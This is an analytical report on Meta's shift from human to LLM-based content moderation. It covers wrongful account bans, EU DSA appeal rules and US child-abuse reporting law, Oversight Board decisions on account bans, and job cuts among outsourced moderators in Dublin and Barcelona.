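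The counts are still useful as a warning. When dozens of similar organisations lose their accounts within weeks, a shared cause is more likely than a series of unrelated mistakes. The cause could be a faulty rule, a new model or a campaign of false reports by opponents, and Meta has the records to find out which.

Complaints like these are also weak evidence of how many violations Meta misses, because people whose accounts are banned have much more reason to complain than people who scroll past a harmful video. Harrison Dupré writes that her publication, Futurism, found AI-generated videos of child abuse that Meta had left up after users reported them.

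### Disputes in the European Union

Under the DSA, users in the EU can take a dispute with a platform to a certified independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received more than 24,000 disputes about six platforms between April 2025 and March 2026. Where it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The table gives the results for Meta's two largest platforms, calculated from the report's counts.

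| Type of dispute | Facebook: cases reviewed | Facebook: overturned | Instagram: cases reviewed | Instagram: overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed the content | 341 | 55% | 167 | 47% |
| Platform left the content up | 599 | 55% | 770 | 71% |
| Left up after a report of hate speech | 385 | 61% | 565 | 74% |

(The last row is part of the row above it.)

These rates do not mean that half of Meta's decisions are wrong, because people who believe a platform treated them unfairly are much more likely to bring a case. For example, a platform might make a million removals, of which 10,000 are wrong. If one in 100 of the wronged users disputes the removal, and one in 10,000 of the others does, the dispute body receives about 100 wrongful removals and 99 correct ones. It then overturns about half of the decisions it reviews, although only 1% of the platform's removals were wrong.

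Campaign groups add to the effect by searching for clear violations and submitting them in bulk. Three such groups, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, supplied about half of the reviewed cases in which a platform had left content up. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of their cases, compared with just under 60% of the rest. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its cases, mostly about hate speech in Slovak. This is worrying evidence about moderation in a smaller language, although digiQ chose which posts to submit.

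Platforms also affect the results, because the Centre usually rules for the user by default if a platform does not send the disputed content. It did this in 72% of its decisions. The overturn rate is 59% without these default decisions and 88% with them. RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body* put the rate in the Centre's first report at more than three-quarters, which presumably includes default decisions.

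Default rulings are most common in disputes over suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible cases. Across all platforms, the Centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could examine, but it could examine so few that the rate may depend heavily on which cases the platforms chose to document. The Centre does not accept cases about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, which excludes many of the bans users have complained about most.

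The Centre's reporting year ended in March 2026, just as Meta began deploying its new systems, so the Centre's figures mainly describe the older process. They will be more useful as a baseline if the next report uses the same categories and the mix of people bringing cases stays similar. Even then, the Centre would need to know which decisions an LLM had made.

### Which system made the wrongful bans?

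The best-known complaints began in the spring of 2025. For months, tens of thousands of people said Meta had wrongly banned them, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 of them contacted the BBC. Meta acknowledged a fault affecting Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem, although it often restored accounts after the BBC asked about them. In California, a children's gym got its accounts back after a television station intervened, according to ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*.

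LLMs are an unlikely cause of these early bans. As of May 2025, Meta had described using them to clear harmless posts from the review queue, not to disable accounts. Some of the mistakes also involved human moderators. A former teacher in London, whom the BBC called Ryan, spent a month appealing an Instagram ban. The BBC understood that a human moderator then checked his case and upheld the ban. Instagram restored his account in late July and apologised, but banned him again soon afterwards.

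Stricter enforcement probably contributed. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children. Schneider (2025) reported in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* that Meta also changed its guidelines to let it disable accounts for liking or saving child abuse content. The guidelines had previously mentioned only restricting some features. The new rule cannot explain bans from April or May, but it may have increased the number later in the year.

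Similar complaints continued into 2026. In February, *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* (Knowles, 2026) described four cases in the Chicago area. Late in March, days after Meta's announcement, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported another wave of bans. A group for affected users in the Philippines reached its limit of 250 members almost at once. The website's writer, who had followed such bans for about a year, thought this wave looked much like the earlier ones, so the new AI may not be the cause despite the timing.

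In July 2026, the New York Times described five users who had lost accounts. One of them, Camille Hanson, ran an English-teaching business in Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for deletion in March over alleged fraud and rejected her appeal a week later. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* adds that Meta never told her which post was the problem. Another user, Athenia Rodney, lost the accounts of her group JuneteenthNY over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken control of them.

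Constantin reports that a Meta spokesman said older tools had banned all five accounts. If so, the cases are evidence against the systems Meta is replacing, and even a reason to replace them. But Meta has an interest in blaming its older tools, and outsiders cannot check the claim. The claim also covers only the original bans, not the problems with the appeals. By then, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking for explanations and human review, and in June the Oversight Board had stressed the need for due process when Meta disables accounts.

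The accusation the insider made to the Financial Times in June is still the most specific one against the LLMs themselves. The Decoder's summary of it gives no examples or figures.

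## Which review tasks do people keep, and which does the law reserve for them?

Meta says that people will keep writing its rules, building and checking its AI models, and making a small number of high-stakes decisions. It has not said who will decide the millions of ordinary appeals made each year. EU law requires human involvement in those appeals, though not in the first decision to remove a post. American law lets a company report suspected child abuse images that no employee has opened, but under some court rulings the police can act on a report more easily if an employee has opened the images.

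### How Meta divides the work

The table compares the plan that Meta published on 19 March 2026 with the main legal rules.

| Task | Meta's plan | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive reviews of graphic content | AI | EU: software may make the first decision alone |
| Scams and drug sales | AI | Same |
| First decisions on threats, bullying and hate speech | Not stated | Same |
| Appeals about posts | Users can still appeal; Meta doesn't say who decides | EU: not by automated means alone |
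| Appeals about disabled accounts | People "play a key role" or make "the final decision" | EU: not by automated means alone |
| Reports to law enforcement | People "play a key role" or handle them | US: companies must report child abuse material, but need not view it first |
| Writing rules, training and testing models | People | EU: yearly risk assessments and outside audits |

Meta gave graphic content, scams and drug sales to AI because the work is repetitive or because offenders keep changing their tactics. Neither reason has much to do with how serious a mistake would be. Meta told the Oversight Board that users can lose their accounts after a single violation for dealing in high-risk drugs, according to the Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). An AI system that misread a post about a prescription could therefore trigger a permanent ban, and a person might review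 the decision only if the user appealed.

Smaller decisions can also add up to a ban. Meta gives an account a strike for many kinds of violation. Each strike lasts a year, and Meta disables an account that reaches a certain number. If LLMs make most of the removals, they will also cause most of the strikes, and an account could reach the limit without a person deciding to close it. Because a model tends to repeat the same mistake, those strikes could come quickly.

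Meta did not say who would make first decisions on threats, bullying and hate speech. People made most of the removals for bullying and threats on Facebook in the EU in early 2025, so this may be the largest part of human reviewers' work whose future is unclear. Meta's phrase "the most complex, high-impact decisions" could include disputed threats, or little beyond Meta's two examples, account appeals and reports to law enforcement.

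Even for those examples, Meta's two documents describe people's role differently. In the newsroom post, Meta wrote that people "play a key role in how we make" such decisions, which would be true if people designed the appeals process and checked one case in twenty. On the companion page, Meta wrote that expert teams handle decisions "like making the final decision on appeals of account disablement". The natural reading is that a person decides every such appeal.

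The stronger wording has a gap too. "Final" may refer to the last stage of a longer process, in which a model rejects the first appeal and only users who appeal again reach a person. Users who are not allowed a second appeal would then never reach one. In September 2026 Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto, lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts. Minutes after she appealed, Meta told her that the case was closed and that she could not appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post based on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News. She said she could reach only chatbots. A person may have looked at her case in those minutes, but only briefly, and Meta never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken.

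When The Canadian Press asked about the case, Meta pointed to a post about its support tools, including the AI support assistant. The assistant takes reports, explains why Meta removed something, lists the user's appeal options and tracks what happens next. It usually answers in under five seconds. Meta has not said that the assistant decides appeals. The Oversight Board thought the assistant could help explain the rules, provided its answers matched them. Meta also began offering the assistant to some people locked out of their accounts. The takeover of about 20,000 Instagram accounts in June showed that this task is riskier. Deciding who owns an account can matter to a user as much as a ban, but Meta did not include it among the decisions it keeps for people.

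### Appeals in the European Union

Article 20 of the DSA gives users a right to complain to a platform that has removed their post, suspended their account or left up something they reported. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not make it "solely on the basis of automated means", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The rule applies only to complaints, so Meta can let software make the first decision alone, as it already did for about four in five posts it removed from Facebook in the EU.

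It is less clear how much human work the rule requires. On a lenient reading, staff could set a model's instructions, check samples of its answers and step in when something looked wrong. On a stricter reading, a person would have to consider every complaint. The DSA's preamble supports the stricter reading because it calls for human review where platforms use automated means to handle complaints, but a preamble only guides interpretation and creates no duties.

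Meta would have enough reviewers to follow the strict reading. Users in the EU contested about 4.2 million decisions on Facebook posts in the first half of 2025. That figure includes complaints from people whose posts Meta removed and from people whose reports it rejected. If a reviewer works 900 hours in six months, spending one minute on each complaint would take about 80 people. Spending ten minutes would take about 780, or 13% of the reviewers Meta most recently reported for the EU. Instagram and account appeals would add to this, though Meta could save time by grouping complaints about identical posts.

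Human review of appeals also affects the error figures that the DSA requires. Under Article 15, platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems, and Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these down by language. Meta's indicator is the share of automated decisions that it later reverses. Suppose software removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and 400 of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal. If human reviewers reverse 320 of those removals, the reported rate is 3.2%. If the same model reviews the appeals and reverses only 40, the rate drops to 0.4%, even though the software made just as many mistakes. A fall in Meta's reversal rate after 2025 would therefore be evidence of fewer mistakes only if people, or at least a clearly different system, still reviewed the appeals.

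Meta reported that in 2025 it manually reviewed all legal notices from users, which claim that content breaks the law, for example because it is defamatory. The only exception was duplicates, to which it applied an earlier human decision. The DSA lets platforms process these notices automatically if they disclose it. Facebook received about 654,000 user notices in the EU in the first half of 2025. Meta removed content under its own rules in response to about 121,000 of them, and restricted content as illegal in response to about 5,200. The median time to a first action was 9.2 hours.

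Meta did not mention these notices in its March 2026 statements. It would be tempted to automate their review, because most of the removals were based on its own rules, which its LLMs already apply. The remaining cases are harder, since a reviewer may have to judge whether a sentence is defamatory under a particular country's law. Meta has to describe its use of automation for notices in each DSA report, so the reports should show whether it has dropped manual review.

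In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that Meta made it too hard to report illegal content and challenge decisions. techyes' *Meta facebook instagram tiktok eu dsa findings*, a copy of a news report, describes "confusing" obstacles and deceptive interface designs. The Commission also objected that users could not add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta could challenge the finding or change its systems, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. The finding concerned Meta's older process, but adding LLMs would not solve the problem with appeals, because neither a model nor a person can consider an explanation that the user had no way to give.

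The DSA's final text, published by the Council of the European Union, also requires the largest platforms to assess their services' risks at least once a year, and before they introduce anything likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider how content moderation affects the risks, including differences between regions and languages. Replacing people in half of all review requests would seem to qualify, but the DSA does not define "critical impact", and Meta might argue that it had only improved an existing process.

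An outside auditor must also check the platform's compliance every year, including with the rule on complaints. The platform pays for the audit and must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer questions. An auditor could therefore find out how many complaints a person had considered, something users and most researchers cannot do. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the platform has a month to say how it will act on the auditor's recommendations or to justify not following them.

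### Reviewer numbers

The DSA requires the largest platforms to report the staff they assign to moderation in the EU for each official language, as Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA* explains. The law sets no minimum number of moderators.

Meta's language counts for early 2025 add up to about 7,900 reviewers, compared with totals of about 7,700 in March 2026 and 5,900 in the next report, according to Social Media Today. The drop of 200 may mean little, because platforms had to adopt a common reporting template for data from July 2025 on, and adding up languages may count some bilingual reviewers twice. The later drop of 1,800, or 23%, is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

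The total doesn't show which languages lost reviewers. All 1,800 could have come from the large Spanish and Portuguese teams, which also cover Latin America, with no cuts in other European languages. Or they could all have come from those other languages, reducing their reviewers from about 2,600 to 800. Meta has to publish the breakdown by language, which matters more than the total to users in Warsaw or Riga.

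As the number of reviewers fell, Instagram grew to 297 million active users in the EU in the first half of 2026, while Facebook was roughly flat at 264 million. According to Social Media Today, Meta's figures for bullying and harassment on Facebook fell by about 30% from the previous six months, and those for hate speech by 19%. But on Instagram, terrorism-related content rose by almost 38% and child sexual exploitation by about 22%. Either fewer people handled the serious cases or software handled more of them.

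### Reporting child abuse material in the United States

American federal law requires companies such as Meta to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible once they know about it. NCMEC is a non-profit that runs a national tip line and passes the tips to the police. The law does not require companies to search for the material, or to have an employee open a file before reporting it. Since 2024, a very large platform that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation and $1 million for later ones. Because the penalty is for failing to report, a company that is unsure has good reason to send the tip.

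The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies, so whether someone has opened the file matters at the next step. Without a warrant, the police can generally repeat a search that a private party has already done, but they cannot go further. An investigator who opens an image that a Meta employee has already viewed learns little that the employee did not know. If only software has flagged the image, the investigator may be the first person to see it.

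The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, considered such a case in *United States v. Wilson* in 2021. Google's software had found that four images attached to Luke Wilson's emails matched images that Google employees had earlier identified as child abuse material. Google reported them automatically, without any employee opening Wilson's files. An investigator in San Diego then opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants to search Wilson's email account and home. The court overturned Wilson's conviction, ruling that the investigator had gone further than Google's search because Google's report gave only a general category for the images, while opening them showed him exactly what they depicted.

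Other courts have disagreed with the Ninth Circuit, so what investigators can do with an unopened file depends partly on where they work. A California state court had upheld the same search of Wilson's files a year earlier. The federal appeals courts for the Fifth and Sixth Circuits also allowed investigators to open matched files without a warrant, partly because an exact match leaves almost no doubt about what a file contains. In 2024 the Second Circuit, which includes New York, followed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning but still let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

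These cases concerned copies of images that a person had already seen. An LLM or a classifier can also flag a new image that no employee has viewed, and the company then has only a model's estimate that the image is illegal. Courts that accepted an exact match might not accept an estimate, even a high-confidence one. Replacing human reviewers with LLMs could therefore create more tips that require a warrant, unless Meta has someone open the files first.

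A tip that nobody has checked can still be useful, because the police can ask a judge for a warrant based on the company's description of the file and details about the account. But this takes time, and some of that time is wasted if the model was wrong. If each warrant takes two hours, 1,000 unopened tips would take 2,000 hours, more than one investigator's working year. A reviewer who takes a minute per file could check all 1,000 in about 17 hours and remove harmless family photos before they reached the police.

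Meta's March statements leave unclear whether its reviewers will open files before the company reports them. Meta wrote that expert teams handle "informing law enforcement when required by law", but the legal duty is to report to NCMEC, which is formally a private organisation. In 2016 another federal appeals court treated NCMEC as part of the government for Fourth Amendment purposes, so the distinction may not matter in court. It could still affect how Meta interprets its own promise. A reviewer could also approve a report without opening the file, which would not meet the objection in *Wilson*. The tip line's form includes a question about whether the company viewed the entire file, so Meta could publish the share of its tips for which it answered yes.

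### The Oversight Board on account bans

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision on a disabled account. Until then it had reviewed only individual pieces of content. Meta chose the case and referred it as a pilot. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a female journalist with a target over her face. The Board agreed that the posts were credible threats and that Meta was right to ban the account permanently.

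The Board was much more critical of how Meta had reached that result. Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist had to ask Meta employees she knew for help, and when they first passed on her complaint, Meta removed only a post containing a sexual insult. It found the threats after they raised the complaint again. A user without such contacts would have had no one to ask. Better software might have caught an image this explicit on the day it appeared, so the case supports part of Meta's argument for using more AI. It also shows that involving people does not guarantee that threats are caught, since people missed these on the first look.

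More than 750 public comments met the Board's conditions. Most came from users who had lost accounts and either didn't know why or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child exploitation material. Others said hackers had used their accounts. Users often complained that software seemed to have made every decision, including those on appeals, some of which failed within moments. Some users opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes support from an agent, but still got no useful help. Meta then banned some of the new accounts because banned users may not open another.

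These comments cannot show how often appeals are fully automated, because they come from people who chose to complain and who can only guess what happened inside Meta. The Board called many of the experiences anecdotal. But a refusal within seconds is fairly strong evidence that nobody considered the case carefully. In July, Constantin also reported that wrongly banned users could often appeal only through more AI.

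The Board argued that it is pointless to "run the same decision through the same automated process" on appeal and expect a different result. It accepted that AI could make reviews more accurate, but wanted users to be able to give written reasons. It also wanted companies to prioritize human review in "edge cases", particularly where one violation is enough for a ban. Meta's companion page had gone further three months earlier, promising that expert teams would make the final decision on every account appeal.

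Choosing which appeals people review is also hard. A system would presumably send them the appeals where its confidence was low. But if a model assigns a 99% probability that a holiday photo shows child abuse, the appeal would not go to a person, even though that user is among those who most need human review. Selecting appeals by the seriousness of the accusation, as the Board also suggests, avoids this problem. People would then review every appeal against an accusation of child exploitation or terrorism, whatever the model's confidence.

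The Board also wanted platforms to tell users what part automation played in a review and in any penalty. EU users already have much of this right, because the DSA requires platforms to say, when explaining a decision, whether they used automated means. The Board's principle would extend it to everyone else. Board member McConnell goes a little further in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, saying users should know how AI was used as well as whether it was. McConnell describes a "constant drumbeat" of users looking for a human being who will listen.

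He also writes that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. Most are probably fake accounts that nobody will try to recover, so the total is a poor guide to the number of appeals. If the owners of one in a thousand appealed, each billion disabled accounts would produce a million appeals, which about 90 full-time staff could review in a year at ten minutes each. If one in a hundred appealed, Meta would need about 900 staff per billion accounts.

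The Board also criticized Meta's penalties. One Meta page says a user may lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes, and another says ten. Instagram has no temporary suspensions. Before a ban, it only stops users from broadcasting live, which is available only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers. Meta had restricted the account in this case ten times, with no apparent effect. A temporary ban on posting would give users a clearer warning and reduce the harm from an AI system's mistakes.

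The digital-rights group SMEX welcomed the decision and said it included many of the group's own proposals. The Board made no formal recommendations, because the case was a pilot, and instead offered principles for the whole industry. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* and Meta both called the Board's points recommendations, but Meta's commitment to respond publicly within 60 days applies to formal recommendations.

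Meta said it welcomed the decision, noted that the Board had upheld the ban, and promised to publish initial responses after a review. Meta had promised in January, in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), to implement whatever the Board decided. Implementing the decision required no action because the account was already gone. Neither statement committed Meta to human review of appeals or to telling users when AI had made a decision.

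The Board still has no general power to hear appeals from banned users, but it has taken a second account case. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on 2 December, concerns an Instagram account that Meta disabled in February. Its profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation, and its name contained a racial slur. The account had posted nothing else. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account decisions, so this case could lead to the first ones Meta has to answer.

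### What makes a human check real

In the Romanian case, two users reported the account and a human reviewer decided that the picture broke Meta's rules. Meta then removed the picture, added a severe strike and disabled the account. The Board's summary does not specify whether the reviewer chose to disable the account or whether that followed automatically. Meta could accurately say that a person was involved either way, but a reviewer who decides only whether a picture shows a banned organisation may not have considered whether the user should lose the account.

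A reviewer's check is useful only if they have enough time to find a mistake. A minute may be enough for a nude photo that a model has confused with a sand dune, but not for an account with ten years of posts. Meta told the Board that when users report an account, it looks at the profile picture, the name, past strikes and a limited number of recent posts. These checks are a sensible start for an appeal too, but they take longer than reviewing one post, and how many of them a reviewer can do will depend on how many appeals Meta requires them to finish in an hour.

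Reviewers also need information that the model did not have. Suppose a hacker takes over a bakery's account and posts child abuse images. A reviewer who sees only the images will confirm that they break the rules and uphold the ban, even though the baker didn't post them. The login records would show a new device in another country an hour earlier, and the reviewer would know to check them if the baker could explain in writing what happened. The Board suggested letting users mark an appeal with a reason such as satire or news reporting, which would also help reviewers know what to look for.

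Finally, reviewers must be free to disagree with the model. Vendor moderators have said that they could lose their jobs if their quality scores showed too many mistakes. If Meta scored reviewers by how often they agreed with the model, they would soon learn to agree. But their freedom needs limits. The Board warned that very broad criteria could lead reviewers to different results in identical cases, while overly detailed ones could make them miss obvious threats. It wanted a more detailed framework that still left room for judgment. Meta claims consistency as one of AI's advantages, and it is probably right about routine cases.

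The share of decisions that reviewers overturn cannot show whether they are checking properly. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 contested bans, and careful reviewers find 45 of them, overturning 4.5% of the bans. If another model makes 500 mistakes in 1,000 contested bans, hurried reviewers who approve almost everything could also find 45. They would overturn the same 4.5% but leave 455 people wrongly banned instead of five.

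Meta could tell these situations apart by secretly adding cases with known answers to the reviewers' queue. The careful reviewers would catch about 90% of the planted mistakes and the hurried ones about 9%. If Meta published the share caught and the median time spent on an appeal, readers would learn far more about human oversight than they can from either of Meta's March wordings.

Individual users also need a record of their own case. In a comment on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, Levi Beers asked Meta to record what triggered each ban, whether a model or a fixed rule was responsible, whether a person reviewed it, and why a permanent ban was necessary. Beers wanted the record available for independent oversight but not published, which would avoid telling scammers how Meta detects them. On users' trust, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues write in *Response to Meta's Account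 Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* that unexplained decisions leave people feeling powerless against "faceless bureaucracies". In the EU, the yearly auditors could already ask for such records, and an entry showing that a reviewer had opened an appeal for only four seconds would be weak evidence of human supervision.

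## What has happened to the outsourced moderators?

Vendors in Barcelona and Dublin have cut more than 2,300 jobs on Meta projects since April 2025. One of the vendors, Covalen, put about 700 more jobs at risk in April 2026. AI is only part of the reason. Meta moved the Barcelona work to other locations, and most of the jobs at risk in Dublin in 2026 belonged to annotators, who label data or write test prompts to train and check AI models.

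### Covalen's first cuts

On 27 November 2025 Covalen told its Dublin staff at a meeting that it was seeking about 400 redundancies, a number it did not confirm publicly. It said changes in demand were common and "require scaling both up and down", according to The Irish Times' *Communications union seeks meeting over proposed job losses at Meta contractor Covalen* (2025). The Communications Workers' Union (CWU), which represents some of the staff, accepted that staff numbers at the firm fluctuate. But its deputy general secretary, Ian McArdle, called the cuts part of a "ripple effect" from Meta's move to AI. A month earlier, Meta had said in the United States that it would cut some content moderation roles because of advances in technology.

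The timing makes the union's explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. Meta announced its plan to rely less on vendors in March 2026, almost four months after the Dublin meeting, though it may have warned the vendors earlier. Many of the staff at risk in this round also did annotation work.

Press reports give both 300 and 400 as the number of job cuts at Covalen because the company announced more cuts than it made. It proposed 420 but had moved 108 people to other work by 6 January, leaving 312, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026). It mainly kept people who had longer service or spoke European languages that were in demand. RTÉ's *Covalen informs Government of threatened job cuts* later put the final number at around 300.

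The union planned strikes for 6, 15, 16 and 23 January, according to The Irish Times' *Union members at Dublin tech firm to strike over redundancy proposals* (2026). Redundancy pay was only one of the issues. About 60 staff in legal operations had already voted for industrial action over their grading. According to CWU's *Covalen workers to strike in Dublin over union recognition* (2026), the union also asked for recognition, a pay review, fairer leave and sick pay, and more remote working. It accused Covalen of trying to dismiss some people just before they reached two years' service and became entitled to redundancy pay. Covalen said it respected the right to strike and would keep talking to its employees directly, but it did not agree to negotiate with the union.

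### The April 2026 announcement

On 27 April 2026 Covalen told staff that another 720 roles were at risk. The Journal reported that more than 500 were in AI annotation and the rest were in content moderation, quality analysis and management. Moderators therefore held fewer than 220 of the roles, and perhaps far fewer. The union soon put the total at 704 and said that more than 500 of those cuts were "definite", according to RTÉ's *CWU calls on Govt to intervene over Covalen job cuts*.

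Managers told the meeting that the reason was a change in "business conditions", not performance. Meta responded with a version of its March statement, but did not say that AI had taken over any of Covalen's work. Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks large job cuts, attributes the restructuring to Meta's strategy of relying less on outside suppliers for moderation.

McArdle said instead that Meta was "tearing up vendor contracts" to pay for its AI investments. If he is right, people could lose their jobs to AI spending even if no model can do their work. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI washing". RTÉ's *Big fears in Big Tech sector over Artificial Intelligence job losses* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that both AI washing and real displacement are happening. The term does not fit Covalen's own account, which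 didn't blame AI.

The large share of annotators suggests that an LLM did not simply take over the moderators' queue. Annotators train AI tools to respond to disturbing prompts or requests about illegal activities, according to The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike after 720 workers on Meta projects*. They also remove some harmful content, so the two jobs overlap. Demand for annotation could fall because a model has finished a stage of training, another model can do the labelling, or Meta has given the project to a different vendor. Neither Covalen nor Meta has said which happened.

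About 400 of these people had less than two years' service at Covalen, and Owen O'Reilly, a content analyst and union representative there, said many had been there for less than a year. A moderator who moves into AI training may therefore find the new job no more secure than the old one.

More than 300 Covalen workers belonged to the CWU, and over 100 of them voted at a meeting in May to strike again. They walked out on 15 May, and RTÉ's *Strike action at outsourcing firm Covalen begins* listed further strikes on 22 and 29 May. On the second strike day, workers planned to gather at Leinster House, the seat of the Irish parliament, and then picket Covalen's offices, according to the Irish Examiner's *Laid off workers at Meta contractor Covalen to mount strike action*. Only a small number protested at parliament. A week later they protested at Meta's Dublin headquarters, where the union's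 head of organising, Fionnuala Ní Bhrógáin, said outsourced workers could not continue as "the shock absorbers for the AI transition", according to RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin*.

The union wanted Covalen to negotiate with it and pay more than the legal minimum. It also wanted ministers to meet its representatives, and Meta to drop a rule that keeps former vendor staff off its projects for six months. The workers' committee also asked what compensation Covalen receives when Meta reduces or ends a contract. The answer would show whether Covalen had money from Meta to pass on to the people losing their jobs.

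By 22 May, Covalen had offered other work to at most 20 people, according to staff estimates in The Irish Times' *Workers at Meta contractor Covalen not allowed to work for other platform* (2026). The company had not improved its redundancy terms and had consistently refused to take the dispute to the Workplace Relations Commission or the Labour Court, the state bodies that help settle such cases.

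No final count for the 2026 round is public. If Covalen cut only the roles the union called definite, a little over 500 people lost their jobs. If it cut all 704 apart from the 20, about 680 did. Adding the first round brings the total to roughly 800 to 1,000, or 40–50% of a Dublin workforce that reports put at about 2,000 both before and after the first cuts.

### Severance

RTÉ explains that Irish law entitles redundant employees to two weeks' pay for each year of service plus one extra week, with weekly pay capped at €600. Employees with less than two years' service get nothing, so about 400 of the people at risk in 2026 did not qualify. The union says AI workers at outsourcing firms in Ireland earn an average of about €32,000 a year, or €615 a week.

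About 350 of Meta's own Irish staff faced redundancy in the same month, on much better terms: 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service, extended health insurance, and help with immigration and finding work. The table applies both formulas to a salary of €32,000.

| Length of service | Legal minimum, as at Covalen | Meta's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | €0 | €11,100 |
| 2 years | €3,000 | €12,300 |
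| 5 years | €6,600 | €16,000 |

The real gap was probably wider, since most Meta employees earn more than €32,000.

The workers' committee said that 58 people missed the two-year mark by a few weeks. If the 400 people without entitlement had joined at an even rate, about four would have reached two years each week, so a few weeks would account for fewer than 58. Covalen may have hired a large group in the spring of 2024, so the figures alone can't show that it chose the date to avoid paying them.

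Covalen could have paid more. Its parent company, the recruitment firm CPL, made a profit of €26.1 million in 2024. Giving 700 people 16 weeks' pay would have cost about €6.9 million, roughly a quarter of that profit. (The Irish press also attributes almost the same profit, on turnover of €722 million, to Covalen itself, but those figures probably cover the whole group.) The Journal reported that two other outsourcing firms, Accenture and Genpact, had offered their redundant staff in Ireland more than the legal minimum.

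### How a contract ends without a layoff at Meta

Meta does not employ its vendors' moderators, so it dismisses nobody when it ends or shrinks a contract. The vendor loses the income, decides whom to let go, and takes on the legal duties. Meta's own announcements included 350 job cuts in Ireland in May 2026 but not a round of cuts twice that size at Covalen.

Ireland's enterprise minister, Peter Burke, told Meta's employees that "the Government will have your back", but The Irish Times reported that Covalen workers who wrote to him said they got formulaic replies.

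Vendor staff in Ireland have rights under the law on collective redundancies. In a workplace with at least 300 employees, the law applies when an employer makes 30 or more people redundant within 30 days, according to a ministerial statement to the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2025). The employer must consult the employees' representatives for at least 30 days. It must also notify the minister at least 30 days before the first dismissal, according to another statement to the Oireachtas (2023).

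Consultation can save jobs, and Covalen redeployed 108 people during its first. But it mostly gives workers time and a chance to be heard. The union wants the government to end employers' power to refuse to deal with a union, and to reform the legal minimum for redundancy pay. Even a cooperative vendor could offer only limited help, because Meta decides how much work there is and does not take part in the consultation.

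Covalen and the union also disagreed about when the 30 days began. Covalen counted them from the video call on 27 April, so that they ended on 27 May. The union argued that the consultation could not begin until the representatives had met management, which they did a week after the call. A week's pay for someone earning €615 a week was equal to a fifth of the redundancy payment due after two years' service.

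Smaller cuts can go unreported. A vendor with 2,000 staff could make 29 people redundant every 30 days, or about 350 a year, without having to notify the minister. The official notices can also overstate job losses because, as a minister told the Oireachtas (2022), employers don't always carry out every redundancy they propose.

### Barcelona and the other vendors

The largest known cut at a Meta vendor in this period happened almost a year before Meta announced its AI plan. Telus International, a Canadian firm, had moderated Facebook and Instagram posts in Barcelona since 2018, in Spanish, Catalan, French, Dutch, Hebrew and Portuguese. On 1 April 2025 a client, which unions identified as Meta, warned Telus that it would suspend the services. Two days later Telus stopped work at noon, asked everyone to leave the building, and put up to 2,000 people on paid leave, according to Landauro's *Meta's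 content moderation contractor to cut 2,000 jobs in Barcelona*. Telus eventually laid off 2,062 people under a deal with the main unions.

Meta said it had moved the work to other locations and was not reducing its review efforts. Telus also said its clients were transferring services elsewhere. The Barcelona staff had worked alongside centres in Bulgaria, Colombia and Portugal, some of them run by other companies. Relocation is a more convincing explanation than AI, because in May 2025 Meta was still describing LLMs as a way to clear harmless posts from the queue. Meta's decision in January 2025 to stop searching for lesser violations may also have reduced the amount of work, although Meta implied otherwise.

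A smaller union, FIST, called the layoffs retaliation. In September 2026 it asked a Barcelona court to cancel them and order the companies to rehire the staff, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). FIST said more than half of those laid off had begun legal action over pay that varied with the language they worked in. Some had also sued over the psychological effects of the work. Lawyers for Meta and Telus said the reasons for the layoffs were economic. The court has not said when it will rule.

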